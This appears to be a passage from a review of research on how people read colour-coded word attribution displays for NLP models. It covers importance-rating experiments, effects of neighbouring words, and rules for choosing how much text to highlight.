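Neither line of work shows which colour scale is best for attribution scores over text. Jacovi and colleagues come closer, because they asked people to rate the importance of coloured words in sentences. They found that the colours of neighbouring words affect the ratings, but they varied the scores and the words and didn't compare colour scales. A direct comparison would show different groups of readers the same text and scores with different hues, scaling or gamma, then ask each group what the model had relied on. There may be no published experiment that does this.

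## How readers judge the importance of a coloured word

A highlight is useful only if readers can infer the approximate score from its colour. If "dull" and "plot" have the same shade of red, a reader should conclude that both words influenced the output equally. Largely the same researchers tested this in two papers, published in 2022 and 2023, by asking people to rate the importance of coloured words. Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings. The word's length, the colours around it, the reader's own opinion of the word and the number of texts the reader had already seen also had effects, most of them small.

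### Rating one word at a time

Schuff and colleagues showed people short sentences from online reviews, such as "Great Service, Thanks Don.", and presented the model as a sentiment classifier. Every word and punctuation mark had a background between white, for a score of 0, and full red, for a score of 1. Below the sentence, people answered a question about one randomly chosen word, such as "How important (1-7) do you think the word 'Don' was to the model?" A 1 meant "not important at all" and a 7 meant "very important", and people could add a comment.

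Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, each rated one word in each of 150 sentences, giving 7,500 ratings. The researchers used three trap sentences to check attention and replaced the one participant who failed all three. They offered no practice round because they wanted to see whether ratings changed with experience. They used a fixed-width font so that a word with twice as many letters had twice as much colour behind it.

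### Why the scores were random

The researchers drew the scores in this study at random, evenly between 0 and 1, rather than taking them from a model, and drew new ones for every participant. With real attribution scores, a word like "amazing" tends to be both strongly coloured and obviously relevant to sentiment, so a high rating could come from the colour or from the word. With random scores, "amazing" is sometimes almost white and the full stop deep red, so a statistical model can separate the two influences over thousands of ratings.

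Schuff and colleagues also argue that an explanation should show what a model did, even if what it did makes no sense. A display that people read correctly only when the highlights look sensible would fail when a developer needs it most, as with the imaginary classifier that counted "Iran" against a film. The drawback of random maps is that many look absurd, and people may discount a colour in an absurd map that they would take seriously in a plausible one. This is one reason to repeat the experiment with real scores.

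The question has no correct answer, because nobody can say whether a word with a score of 0.6 deserves a 4 or a 5. The researchers therefore compared the ratings of words of the same colour. If eight-letter words get higher ratings than three-letter words in the same shade, then length is affecting how people read the display.

### From ratings to curves

The analysis used an ordinal generalized additive mixed model. An ordinal model treats ratings as ordered categories, without assuming that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. It places each judgement on a hidden continuous scale and estimates the six cut points between adjacent ratings. In the English study the cut points were −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.1 and 9.22, so a value of 6 on the hidden scale corresponds to a rating of 5.

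"Additive" means that the value on the hidden scale is a sum of separate curves, one for each factor, and "mixed" means that the sum also has terms for individual readers. Leaving out some of the terms, it looks like this:

$$z = f_1(\text{saturation}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + b_r + c_r \cdot \text{saturation}$$

Here $z$ is the value on the hidden scale, $b_r$ is reader $r$'s tendency to give high or low ratings, and $c_r$ is the extra strength of that reader's response to colour. The fitting procedure estimates each curve $f$ from the data. A curve can rise and then fall, but the procedure penalises needless bends and completely flattens any curve that the data don't support. The full model also has terms for individual sentences and for pairs of factors, such as word length combined with colour.

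The reader terms were necessary because people differed a great deal in how high their ratings were overall and in how strongly they responded to colour. In the English study, the particular sentence made almost no difference once the model accounted for its length and the properties of its words.

### Colour, word length and practice

Saturation had the largest effect in the English study. Readers understood that stronger colour meant greater importance, and their ratings rose with saturation over almost the whole range, with a slight irregularity near full red.

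For words of the same colour, ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. "Tiresome" would tend to get a higher rating than "dull" in the same shade. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger patch of colour behind a longer word. That seems right, because the effect disappeared in a later study that replaced the coloured backgrounds with bars of equal width. The fall after eight characters is harder to explain. The effect of length also varied with colour, with how common the word was and with how many sentences the reader had already rated. The researchers left part of this for later work.

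Ratings also rose over the 150 sentences, with no sign of levelling off by the end. The researchers suggest that people rate cautiously at first, to leave room for stronger colours, and less cautiously once they know the range. If so, someone disputing a single decision may read a highlight as weaker than would a developer who has seen hundreds of coloured texts and knows the range.

### Reading colours against each other

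A word's importance rating depended on both its colour and how strong that colour ranked within the sentence. Readers tend to rate a word lower when changes to the other words' colours move it from the strongest to the fifth strongest, even though its own shade stays the same.

Some participants described in their comments how they rated a word by comparing its colour with that of other words. One gave "Best" a 2 on the seven-point scale in "Best Electrician in Florence" because it was light pink and other words were a deeper red. Another used the scale almost as a ranking, counting four levels of highlight in "Absolutely amazing job!" and giving "Absolutely" a 3 because they judged it the third darkest.

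Words in longer sentences also got lower ratings. Schuff and colleagues argue that a longer sentence shows a wider range of colours, so people are reluctant to give a very high rating to anything short of the maximum. The arithmetic of random scores supports this, since a word scoring 0.7 has a 49% chance of being the strongest in a three-word sentence but only a 4% chance in a ten-word one. The effects of rank and sentence length are therefore hard to separate, although the model had a curve for each.

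Readers judge a word partly by its rank in the sentence, which slightly weakens the case for fixed scaling. If the display ignores signs, a fixed maximum gives "Friday" in "The film opens on Friday" the same faint shade as "acting" in the review. But "Friday" is the strongest word in its sentence and "acting" is only the sixth strongest in the review, so readers would probably rate "Friday" higher. The difference should be small because shade matters much more than rank.

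### The reader's own opinion

Readers were asked how much each word mattered to the model, but their answers partly reflected how much it mattered to them. In the English study, they rated strongly negative and strongly positive words higher than neutral words of the same colour, and gave slightly positive words the lowest ratings. Psychologists use the term attribute substitution for this tendency to answer an easier question in place of a similar, harder one.

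In the comments, two participants described ratings where their own opinion conflicted with the colour. One gave a 3 to a red full stop in "Room was amazing.", being unsure why a full stop would be important "even though the AI coded it as red color". Here, opinion partly overrode the colour. The other rated the word "best", shown alone in a light shade. This participant thought that the only word in a text ought to be important but gave it a 2 because of the colour.

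The ratings could reflect either attribute substitution or a sensible use of prior knowledge, and they can't be used to tell the two apart. A reader who is unsure how strong a shade is, but knows that sentiment classifiers usually rely on emotional words, could reasonably use that knowledge to choose a rating. Either way, the result is equally unhelpful to a developer, because readers underrate the words that look irrelevant, and a strong highlight on such a word is often a sign of a fault in the model.

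Participants also misread very pale colours. They saw pale words as uncoloured, and assumed that the model had ignored uncoloured words. One participant wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice" the surname in "David Bundren is the Tire GooRoo." The scores have no sharp boundary between ignored and used words, since 0.03 is as far from 0 as 0.53 is from 0.50. Designers therefore can't rely on faint colours to show readers weak influences.

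### Repeating the experiment

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers, who gave 3,750 ratings of words in German sentences. The model's supposed task was now fact checking, and the scores were again random. Colour, word length, sentence length and order of presentation all affected the ratings again, though the shapes of some effects changed. The word-length curve levelled off after about 15 characters instead of falling after eight, perhaps because German words are longer. Ratings stopped rising about halfway through the experiment. The German sentences were longer, so participants had seen more colours by then.

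In German, a word's rank within the sentence had no clear effect on its rating, but capital letters and grammatical role did. Time expressions such as "today" and numbers got especially high ratings. Schuff and colleagues point out that dates and numbers matter more for checking a fact than for judging sentiment. This would be another case of people rating what they would have looked at themselves.

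A third study replaced the random scores with integrated gradients from a real sentiment classifier. Sixty new participants gave 9,000 ratings, but they saw only a third of their sentences in the plain colour display. The rest had bars or corrected colours, which a later section covers. In the plain display, colour, word length and rank affected the ratings, as did word frequency for the first time. Order, sentence length and sentiment had no significant effect, though sentiment came close, with a p-value of 0.063. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this strong if the factor made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. The plain display received only about 3,000 ratings, making this a weaker test than the first study, so it may have missed small effects.

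Jacovi and colleagues then ran the experiment on 150 sentences from Wikipedia, again with fact checking as the supposed task. Sixty-four people saw random scores, not counting 12 whom the researchers excluded for failing attention checks. Another 36 saw SHAP scores from a real language model. The table shows the results from all five data sets. "Yes" means the factor had a significant effect on the ratings, and a dash means the researchers reported no result.

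| Factor | English reviews, random | German, random | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Order of presentation | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rank within the sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
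| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sentiment | yes | – | no | – | – |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |

Jacovi and colleagues write that the effect of capital letters also appeared with SHAP scores, but their results table seems to give a p-value of 0.71, so the effect is listed here as "no".

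Excluding those for saturation, the table has 42 results, and 22 are significant. Chance alone would produce about two. Readers were clearly responding to more than the colour. Only word length had an effect every time, though order of presentation had one in all but one case. Both effects are likely in a similar display. The effects of sentiment, word position and word frequency each appeared once, and may depend on the texts or the task.

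The evidence for relative judgement is more mixed than the comments suggest. Rank had an effect in three of the five data sets, and sentence length only in the first two. Some people clearly compare words with each other, but the size of the effect seems to depend on the material, and the experiments don't show why there was no effect in German.

### Assimilation and contrast between neighbouring words

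Jacovi and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to test whether the colour of one word affects how people read the word beside it. Their example is a sentence about a company with headquarters "in New York since its IPO". An attribution method may score "New" and "York" separately, but people read them as one name. If "New" is much redder than "York", readers may treat some of the colour on "New" as belonging to "York".

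Psychologists use the term assimilation when a judgement moves towards something nearby, and contrast when it moves away. Suppose "York" has a saturation of 0.5. Under assimilation, a strongly coloured "New" would raise the rating of "York". Under contrast, a strongly coloured "since" on the other side would make "York" look weak and lower its rating.

The researchers counted two neighbouring words as a unit if they formed a small grammatical phrase and also occurred together unusually often in a large collection of Wikipedia sentences, as "ice hockey" and "Air Force" do. They then added curves to the statistical model for the difference in colour between the rated word and each neighbour, while keeping the earlier factors, such as word length. The next table shows the results, with p-values in brackets.

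| Neighbour | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| On the left, in the same phrase | assimilation (0.038) | no clear effect (0.49) |
| On the right, in the same phrase | no clear effect (0.58) | assimilation for pale words, contrast for medium ones (0.01) |
| On the left, not in the same phrase | contrast (0.002) | no clear effect (0.37) |
| On the right, not in the same phrase | contrast (0.049) | no clear effect (0.06) |

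With random scores, "New" affected the rating of "York", but not the other way round. The assimilation appeared when the rated word had a medium colour, between about 0.25 and 0.75, and not when it was nearly white or fully red. Unrelated neighbours on either side produced contrast.

With SHAP scores, the colour of the later word in a phrase affected the rating of the earlier one instead. A strongly coloured "York" raised the rating of a pale "New" but lowered the rating of a medium-coloured "New". Jacovi and colleagues suggest the difference arises because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other, whereas random scores don't. The SHAP experiment also had little more than half as many participants as the random-score experiment, which makes small effects easier to miss.

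The researchers say both experiments show that neighbours matter, that left and right differ, and that phrases differ from unrelated words. This is broadly true, but no row of the table has a significant effect in both columns. The pattern with random scores held up when the researchers changed their definition of a phrase, but that check reused the same ratings. The evidence supports the claim that neighbouring colours can change how people read a word. Designers can't yet use it to predict whether a given neighbour will raise or lower a rating.

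The researchers base their explanation on work by Jens Förster and colleagues, who found that attending to the whole leads to assimilation and attending to details leads to contrast. A familiar phrase might make people look at the whole phrase, while an unrelated neighbouring word makes them look at each word separately. This fits the results for random scores fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the influence changed sides with SHAP.

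Jacovi and colleagues conclude that it may be wrong to colour single words. Giving "New York" one score and one colour would stop readers from judging "New" and "York" by each other's colours, but the words around the name could still affect how important it seems.

### How large the effects are

With thousands of ratings, a statistical model can detect effects that are too small to matter in practice. The published plots make this easy to overlook because each curve has its own vertical scale and fills its panel. As with per-text scaling, a small effect looks as big as a large one.

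The plots in *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing* (Schuff, 2024), a dissertation that brings the experiments together, show how the effects compare in size. For the English study, the axis labels run from 0 to 10 on the hidden scale for colour and from 5.2 to 6.0 for word length. The cut points between ratings are about two units apart, so going from white to full red changes the rating by about five points, while going from a very short word to an eight-letter word changes it by less than half a point. The axes for sentence length, rank, order and sentiment cover similarly narrow ranges.

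The largest word-length effect in English is about as strong as a change of eight percentage points in saturation. In the review, with per-text scaling, "dull" has 100% of full colour and "slow" has 63%, so no plausible difference in length would make "slow" look more important. "Great" has 69%. If a display ignores signs, that is only six points ahead of "slow", and a difference in length could decide which of two words that close looks more important.

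The German effects may be larger. The axis labels for word length span 2.5 units and the cut points are closer together, about 1.7 units apart, so the effect could exceed one rating point. But the axis range also includes the margin of error, which is wide with only 25 participants. The estimated effect for words written entirely in capitals was 1.91 units, also about one rating point, with a standard error of 0.96, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to two points.

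With random scores, the largest effect of a neighbouring word came from the left-hand word in a phrase. In Schuff's plot, this effect spans about one unit between the most and least favourable combinations of colours. If the cut points were about as far apart as in the earlier studies, one unit is roughly half a rating point, and most real pairs of words would show a smaller effect.

Schuff titles this part of the dissertation "Heatmaps Considered Harmful", which is too strong for the average effects in the English data. But averages can hide large differences between readers. The statistical model fitted a separate response to colour for each reader, but the same curves for word length and sentiment for all readers. A few people who relied heavily on their own opinion would barely change a shared curve, and Schuff and colleagues suspect that effects of this kind vary more between people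 than the visual ones do.

### Other readers, texts and colours

All the participants were crowdworkers or members of an online participant pool, and none of the studies tested developers, doctors or people affected by a real decision. A developer who knows how attribution works might pay less attention to a word's meaning or have firmer opinions about which words a classifier should use. Jacovi and colleagues describe their study as a "proof of existence" for one common setting. They advise designers to test their own display or plan for the same effects in case they occur.

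The texts were also short, with at most about 11 tokens in the English reviews, so a reader could compare every colour at a glance. In a contract or a medical report, most words are off the screen or forgotten, and a reader may compare a word only with others in its paragraph. Nobody has shown whether rank or neighbouring words matter more or less in such texts than in short ones.

The reviews were coloured on a single red scale with no negative scores. Participants therefore never had to decide whether a strong blue word is as important as a strong red one, as readers of a two-hue display must. The fixed-width font also helped the researchers measure the effect of area, but most displays use fonts in which "ill" is much narrower than "mom". In those displays, a word's width on the screen probably predicts the effect better than its number of letters.

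The age of the experiments matters less here than it does for studies of how well AI performs. The random-score studies didn't involve a model, and people's perception of red has not changed since 2022, although their expectations of AI may have. Participants who use chatbots every day may have different ideas about which words a model needs, and this could change how their own opinions influence the ratings.

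No one seems to have repeated the importance-rating experiments since 2023. The closest recent work, *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), instead reports how useful people found highlighted words in medical documents. They rated coloured backgrounds higher for systematic reviews and broad syntheses than for other types of document, but usefulness ratings don't show whether readers understood the scores behind the colours.

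An importance rating has a similar limit, because it records a reader's impression and not what the reader can do with the display. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) had 200 people use a sentiment classifier, varying the explanations it gave and how randomly it behaved. The explanations changed how predictable the classifier seemed, but not how accurately people predicted its answers.

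## Deciding how much text to highlight

Participants in the importance-rating studies often saw pale words as uncoloured and assumed that the model had not used them. So even when a display colours every word, readers see only some of them as highlighted. A designer can choose which words those are, rather than leaving it to chance, by highlighting only part of the text.

The amount of text highlighted affects how narrowly the model seems to have focused. Readers see only the colour, and a designer can put most of it on a few words without changing the scores, even if those words hold only a small share of the total attribution.

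### Measuring concentration

To treat positive and negative scores alike, take the absolute value of each score and divide it by the total for the text:

$$p_i = \frac{|s_i|}{\sum_j |s_j|}$$

In the review "The plot is dull and slow, but the acting is great", the absolute scores add up to 0.90, so "dull", with a score of 0.32, has a share of 36%. The simplest measure of concentration is the combined share of the top $k$ words. With $k = 3$, "dull", "great" and "slow" account for 0.74 of the 0.90, or 82%.

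That figure depends on the choice of $k$ and ignores how the rest of the total is divided. The effective number of words takes every share into account:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the entropy of the shares, a standard measure of how evenly something is divided. The effective number is $n$ when $n$ words have equal shares, and 1 when a single word has the entire share. Words with a score of zero don't affect it.

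The effective number for the review is about 5.1, which may seem high for a text with three large scores, but entropy gives small shares a good deal of weight. The three words that score 0.01 together hold only 3% of the total, yet without them the effective number would be 4.5. Scores that small may be noise, so a comparison of two methods should treat them the same way in both. Long texts also have more small scores, so it makes sense to divide the effective number by the number of words when the lengths differ.

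A third measure is the number of spans, or unbroken runs of highlighted words. It applies only to the display, because spans don't exist until someone decides which words to highlight. Highlighting "dull", "slow" and "great" produces three spans. Highlighting the phrase "dull and slow" along with "great" colours four words but produces only two spans, so the reader has fewer places to look.

### The same scores in different colours

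The designer can change the effective number of the visible colour without changing the model, the text or the eleven scores. If colour is proportional to score, the colour has the same effective number as the scores, 5.1. If the designer paints the top three words in full colour and leaves the rest white, the effective number falls to 3, and with only "dull" painted it falls to 1. Applying a gamma of 0.5 to the original colours would raise it to 7.4.

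Attribution methods also differ in how concentrated their scores are, regardless of the display. Huang and Chan added up the scores, each between 0 and 1, that several methods gave to film reviews for the same Llama model. If a display used those scores directly as saturations, the total colour would average the equivalent of 8 fully coloured tokens for Value Zeroing, which blanks out the model's internal representation of a token, 18 for integrated gradients and 62 for Huang and Chan's own method. A reader could easily conclude that the model had used a few words of the review from the Value Zeroing display, but most of the review from Huang and Chan's.

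Huang and Chan wanted to compare the methods' faithfulness without favouring those with higher scores, so they raised each method's scores to a power chosen to give all methods the same average. This is the same operation as gamma, and it makes a map denser or sparser.

### Rules for choosing the words

The review is an easy case, because its scores drop sharply from 0.20 for "slow" to 0.06 for "but". A text with nearly equal scores is a better test of a selection rule. Suppose the same classifier reads "Our screening began late because the trains were delayed by snow", also gives it a 0.90 probability of being negative, and the method returns these invented scores:

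| Our | screening | began | late | because | the | trains | were | delayed | by | snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.035 | 0.041 | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

These scores add up to 0.40, like those in the review, but the effective number of words is almost 11, the maximum for eleven words. The next table shows which words each rule would highlight and what share of the total absolute score those words hold.

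| Rule | Review | Sentence about the trains |
|---|---|---|
| Top three words | dull, great, slow (82%) | late, delayed, screening (30%) |
| Top 10% of words, here one word | dull (36%) | late (10%) |
| Every score of at least 0.10 | dull, great, slow (82%) | none |
| Every score of at least half the highest in the text | dull, great, slow (82%) | all eleven (100%) |
| Fewest words that hold 80% of the total | dull, great, slow (82%) | all except "the" and "were" (83%) |

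Four of the five rules agree on the review, so a designer who tried them only on similar texts would see little reason to choose between them. On the second text, the rules' results range from no highlights to a fully coloured sentence.

The top-three rule makes the scores look more concentrated than they are. "Screening" gets a highlight and "trains" gets none, though their scores differ by only 0.002. In full colour, "late", "delayed" and "screening" would look just as decisive as "dull", "great" and "slow". Together they also plausibly suggest an unhappy audience, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

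A fixed percentage has the same fault, but the number of highlighted words grows with the text. Ten per cent is one word here and thirty in a 300-word review, and there is no reason to expect a model to rely on thirty words just because the reviewer wrote 300.

With a score cut-off, a highlight means the same thing in every text. But a confident prediction can come with no highlights, and a reader might then think the model had no basis for it. A small change in the cut-off can also greatly change how much is highlighted. In the sentence about the trains, a cut-off of 0.042 would highlight nothing and a cut-off of 0.033 would highlight everything.

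The cumulative rule, which takes the fewest words that reach a chosen share of the total score, seems the best default of the five. The number of words it selects depends on how concentrated the scores are. Colouring nine words out of eleven is a fair picture of a model that drew a little on everything, though it may look useless. However, the rule ignores the absolute size of the scores. In "The film opens on Friday", where the whole text moved the output by only 0.05, "Friday" and one other word account for 80% of the total and would be highlighted. A designer can combine the rule with fixed scaling so that those two highlights are very faint.

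All five rules can rank words by absolute score, as in the table, or include only words with positive scores. With only positive scores, the top-three rule would highlight "but" instead of "great", and the display would omit the one strong word that counted against the prediction.

Another option is to let the reader move a threshold, which shows how the scores are distributed. As the reader lowers the threshold on the review, "dull" is highlighted at 0.32, followed by "great" and "slow", and then no other word is highlighted until 0.06. In the other sentence, no words are highlighted until 0.041, and then all eleven are highlighted almost at once. But some readers will never move the threshold, so the designer still has to choose a good starting point.

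Whichever rule is used to choose how much text to highlight, a line under the text can correct much of the false impression that the highlighted words hold most of the evidence. For example, it could read "The highlighted words hold 30% of the total attribution."

### Two examples from 2026

To keep the examples in their paper readable, Huang and Chan mark only the top 10% of tokens for each method and don't show the scores. For one long negative review, they show only the sentence with the decisive phrase. Their method marks "very little positive", while others tend to mark only "positive" or a nearby token. The figure makes that contrast easy to see, but it gives every method the same number of marks, so it hides the differences in density that the paper is about.

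Huang and Chan's results give some reason to doubt highlighting very few tokens. One of their tests keeps each token with a probability that depends on its score and checks how close the model's output stays to the original. The attribution methods did better than random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the input on average. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the model needs the surrounding context or because the methods rank the top tokens wrongly. If the ranking is wrong, a display of the top 10% will often show the wrong tokens.

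*VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026), a tool for showing which words in a prompt matter, filters out common words before highlighting. This removes clutter, but it also prevents a developer from discovering that a model relies on "the", a full stop or another token that shouldn't matter. Many standard lists of common words also include "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

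*VISTA* gives each word in the prompt a fixed vector from GloVe, an older collection of word vectors, adds the vectors up, and scores each word by how much the sum changes when that word is left out. This calculation doesn't use the language model, so the scores would be the same for any model that received the prompt, and the highlights can't show what a particular model did.

*VISTA* also shows how a scoring formula can concentrate the scores. It multiplies three measures of change, and in the example "The AI system processes natural language effectively", "AI" gets 38% of the total score. The first measure alone would give it 22% and rank the seven words in the same order. Ahmed and colleagues consider the wider range an advantage because it makes words easier to tell apart, but it also makes the prompt seem to depend more heavily on one word.

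### Choosing the length by testing the model

All the rules so far use only the scores. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, also rerun the model to decide how many words to select for each text. They rank the words by score and mask the top word, then the top two, and so on up to a limit. They measure how far each masking moves the model's output from the original, and select the number of words that moves it furthest. The limit was 10% or 20% of the text, depending on the dataset. For sentiment sentences averaging 18 words, 20% is about four words, while for reading-comprehension texts averaging 305 words it is about sixty.

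This method can distinguish models that look identical in a colour display, such as models A and B from earlier. Model A needs either "dull" or "slow", so only masking both words changes the output, and the method selects both. Model B needs both words, so masking "dull" alone is enough. If the program breaks ties in favour of the shorter selection, it highlights only one word for model B. That display would also be misleading, because model B needs "slow" just as much.

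The program can also choose between the highest-scoring separate words and the highest-scoring unbroken span. Across four datasets, Chrysostomou and Aletras found that masking the selected words changed the output more when the scoring method, length and type of selection were chosen separately for each text than when they were the same for every text. The comparison favours the per-text selections, because the program picks whichever selection changes the output most. They didn't test the selections on readers.

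Each length tried requires one run of the model. On long texts, the researchers increased the length in steps of 2% of the text instead of one token at a time, which made the process about seven times faster with similar results.

### Highlighting phrases

A designer can also reduce the number of separate highlights by scoring phrases. If the review is divided into "The plot is", "dull and slow", "but" and "the acting is great", the sums of the word scores are 0.05, 0.53, 0.06 and −0.24. "Dull and slow" has 60% of the total absolute score, and the effective number of phrases is 2.7 out of four. Highlighting the top two phrases colours seven words in two spans, while highlighting the top three words colours three separate spans. The phrases are easier to read, but the colour also covers "the acting is", which had almost no effect. Scoring each phrase as a single unit might give different numbers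 from these sums, as it did with "raining cats and dogs".

In *CafGa*, Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) present a tool that lets people choose the phrases themselves. The user marks groups of words, and the program deletes random combinations of groups from the text. It asks the language model for ten answers to each altered text and counts how many meet a condition, such as containing the word "no". It uses these counts to estimate a Shapley value for each group.

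In one worked example, a customer doesn't want raw meat, and GPT-4o mini correctly declines to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Scoring whole sentences highlights the two that contain these facts, but doesn't show whether the model used the fact that tartare was the only dish. When the user scores phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish" separately, those phrases get high scores, and the explanation's fidelity rises from 0.77 to 0.96.

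Fidelity measures how quickly the model's answer changes as the program removes the highest-scoring groups, and how quickly the answer returns as the program adds them to an empty text. The program counts words removed rather than groups, so that large groups don't have an unfair advantage. Any finer division would probably produce some of the rise in fidelity, because smaller groups let the program remove the decisive words without the harmless ones around them. The check is still valuable, since people are likely to mark the phrases they already believe are important.

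Boyle and colleagues tested the tool with ten people, six of whom had experience with machine learning. All ten made explanations for five kinds of task. Four other people with a background in machine learning then compared some of these with explanations from two automatic methods. They picked the human-made explanation as the most helpful of the three 64% of the time, against 28% and 8% for the automatic ones. They picked it most often, 75% of the time, for questions that required combining several facts.

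With ten sets and four judges, these percentages come from at most forty choices. The judges also compared whole explanations that differed in several ways, including how finely they divided the text and how much effort a person had put into them. The result suggests that people who understand a text can divide it more helpfully than an algorithm. It doesn't show that phrases help readers more than single words do, or that the judges understood the model better. The people without machine-learning experience rated the tool's ease of use at 3.0 out of 7, so it is better suited to developers than to the public.

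### How much text a reader needs

Researchers who build models that select their own rationales have usually preferred short ones, assuming that people find them easier to understand. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* They built a model that selects a set percentage of the text and predicts the sentiment from those words alone. They chose 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly and produced five selections from each, ranging from 10% to 50% of the text. For comparison, they selected the same amounts of text at random.

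Mechanical Turk workers saw only the selected words of each review. Ellipses of random length replaced the other words and hid the review's length. Participants guessed whether the full review was positive or negative and said how confident they were. The 110 participants completed 1,169 assignments of five reviews each, and nobody saw the same review twice.

At 10%, people's accuracy was 0.61 with the model's selections and 0.63 with random words. The model's selections became more useful as they got longer. The table gives F1 scores for how well people identified negative reviews. F1 combines precision (the share of reviews they called negative that were negative) with recall (the share of negative reviews they found), and a perfect score is 1.

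| Share of the text shown | Words selected by the model | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that accuracy gains flatten at around 40%, well above the 10% to 30% that most earlier work selected from the same reviews. The plateau is clear for negative reviews but less clear for positive ones, where F1 rose from 0.81 at 40% to 0.85 at 50%.

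The result at 10% is best read as a tie. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference (p = 0.02), but their test compared which labels people chose, coded as 1 and 2, rather than how often they were right. The standard deviations they give, 0.71 and 0.54, are also too large for numbers that can only be 1 or 2. Even so, very short selections were no better than random ones, which is a poor result for a method meant to find the important words.

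One likely reason is missing context. In an example from the paper, a model selects "life-affirming" from the phrase "not life-affirming" and predicts a positive review. A reader who sees only the selected word would make the same mistake, but highlighting it in the full review lets the reader see the "not" as well.

The 40% figure comes from an experiment that tested whether the selected words were enough by themselves, with everything else hidden. It applies directly to a display that shows only extracts, such as a list of flagged phrases for a moderator. It is not a recommendation for highlighting within a fully visible text, where readers can see the context anyway and highlighting 40% of the words might make the important ones harder to find.

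### Sparse and full highlights in a visible text

An earlier experiment did leave the full text visible. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, asked people to judge comments from Wikipedia discussion pages with the help of an unreliable model. Participants predicted what share of other people had found each comment toxic, choosing from four ranges. The researchers deliberately included many comments the model had got wrong, to test whether highlights would help people notice its mistakes.

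Each word was either highlighted in plain red or left unmarked, and the highlights came in three versions. The "full" version marked everything that the model classified as toxic. The researchers had presented this kind of model in *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (Carton, 2018), where a second component tries to predict toxicity from the unselected words, which pushes the first component to select everything toxic. They argued that moderators may need complete explanations more than short ones. The "partial" version kept only the stretch of the full selection that best supported the model's prediction by itself. The "keyword" version used a much simpler model to mark single toxic words, regardless of context.

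Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 48 comments each. The table covers the four conditions in which they also saw the model's prediction.

| Highlights | Correct answers | Agreement with the model | Toxic comments judged non-toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 11.87 |
| Full | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 9.95 |
| Partial | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 10.65 |
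| Keyword | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 9.88 |

Neither sparser version differed significantly from the full one on any measure. But people took about two seconds less per comment with full highlights than with none.

The experiment could have missed a real difference between the versions. Carton and colleagues planned for an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points in accuracy, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. The model also rated about half of the comments as non-toxic, and all three versions highlighted little or nothing in those. The partial version differed from the full one only when the model had marked several separate stretches. Comments that looked the same in both conditions would have diluted any effect of showing less. The researchers advise future studies to choose texts where the versions differ.

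Results from people who saw no prediction suggest what such a study might find. With full highlights, they wrongly judged 35.3% of toxic comments to be non-toxic, compared with 27.6% without highlights. But they less often judged non-toxic comments to be toxic (13.3% instead of 17.9%). Carton and colleagues think that people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked toxic content elsewhere. If so, readers are more likely to miss a relevant word when only other words are highlighted than when nothing is. The partial version had the highest rate of missed toxic comments in the table, which fits this explanation, but the difference from the full version could be chance (p = 0.43).

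This favours fuller highlighting when missing a word could do harm, as in moderation. There is also some support for highlighting less. *DxHF* (2025), a paper on collecting human feedback for language models, cites a study by Joshi and Vogel in which limiting how many words readers could highlight improved their reading performance. The improvement may have come from the thought readers put into choosing what to mark, and readers of an attribution display don't make that choice.

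### Colour on a model's answers

Most recent experiments with dense colouring have coloured text written by a language model. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw each word of the answer on a red background, which was darker where the model had been less certain of the word. To avoid overwhelming readers, the display made only words above an adjustable threshold stand out.

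People in this group agreed with the model in 73.0% of cases, compared with 67.4% in a group that saw no uncertainty information. The two groups were about equally accurate, at 64.8% and 65.7% respectively. Some participants used the colours as an "attention guide" that showed them what to check, while others called them "visual noise". Everyone in the group had the threshold control, so the experiment can't show whether the control helped.

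*Calibrating Trustworthiness* (Coscia, Duwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool with even more to highlight. It checks a tutoring chatbot's answers against 20 measures, such as whether an answer contradicts the textbook, and one phrase can fail several of them. The team tried two ways of showing this. One darkens the highlight with each additional failure, and the other stacks a coloured underline for each failure below the words. The highlights appear only when the user opens the explanation for a measure, so most of the text stays clear most of the time.

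Twelve learning engineers, who develop educational software, used the tool to choose the better of two answers. When they could see the measures, their agreement with each other rose from 0.40 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the highlights were one part of a panel that also had charts, tables and written explanations, and most participants looked at the panel last, after reading the answers.

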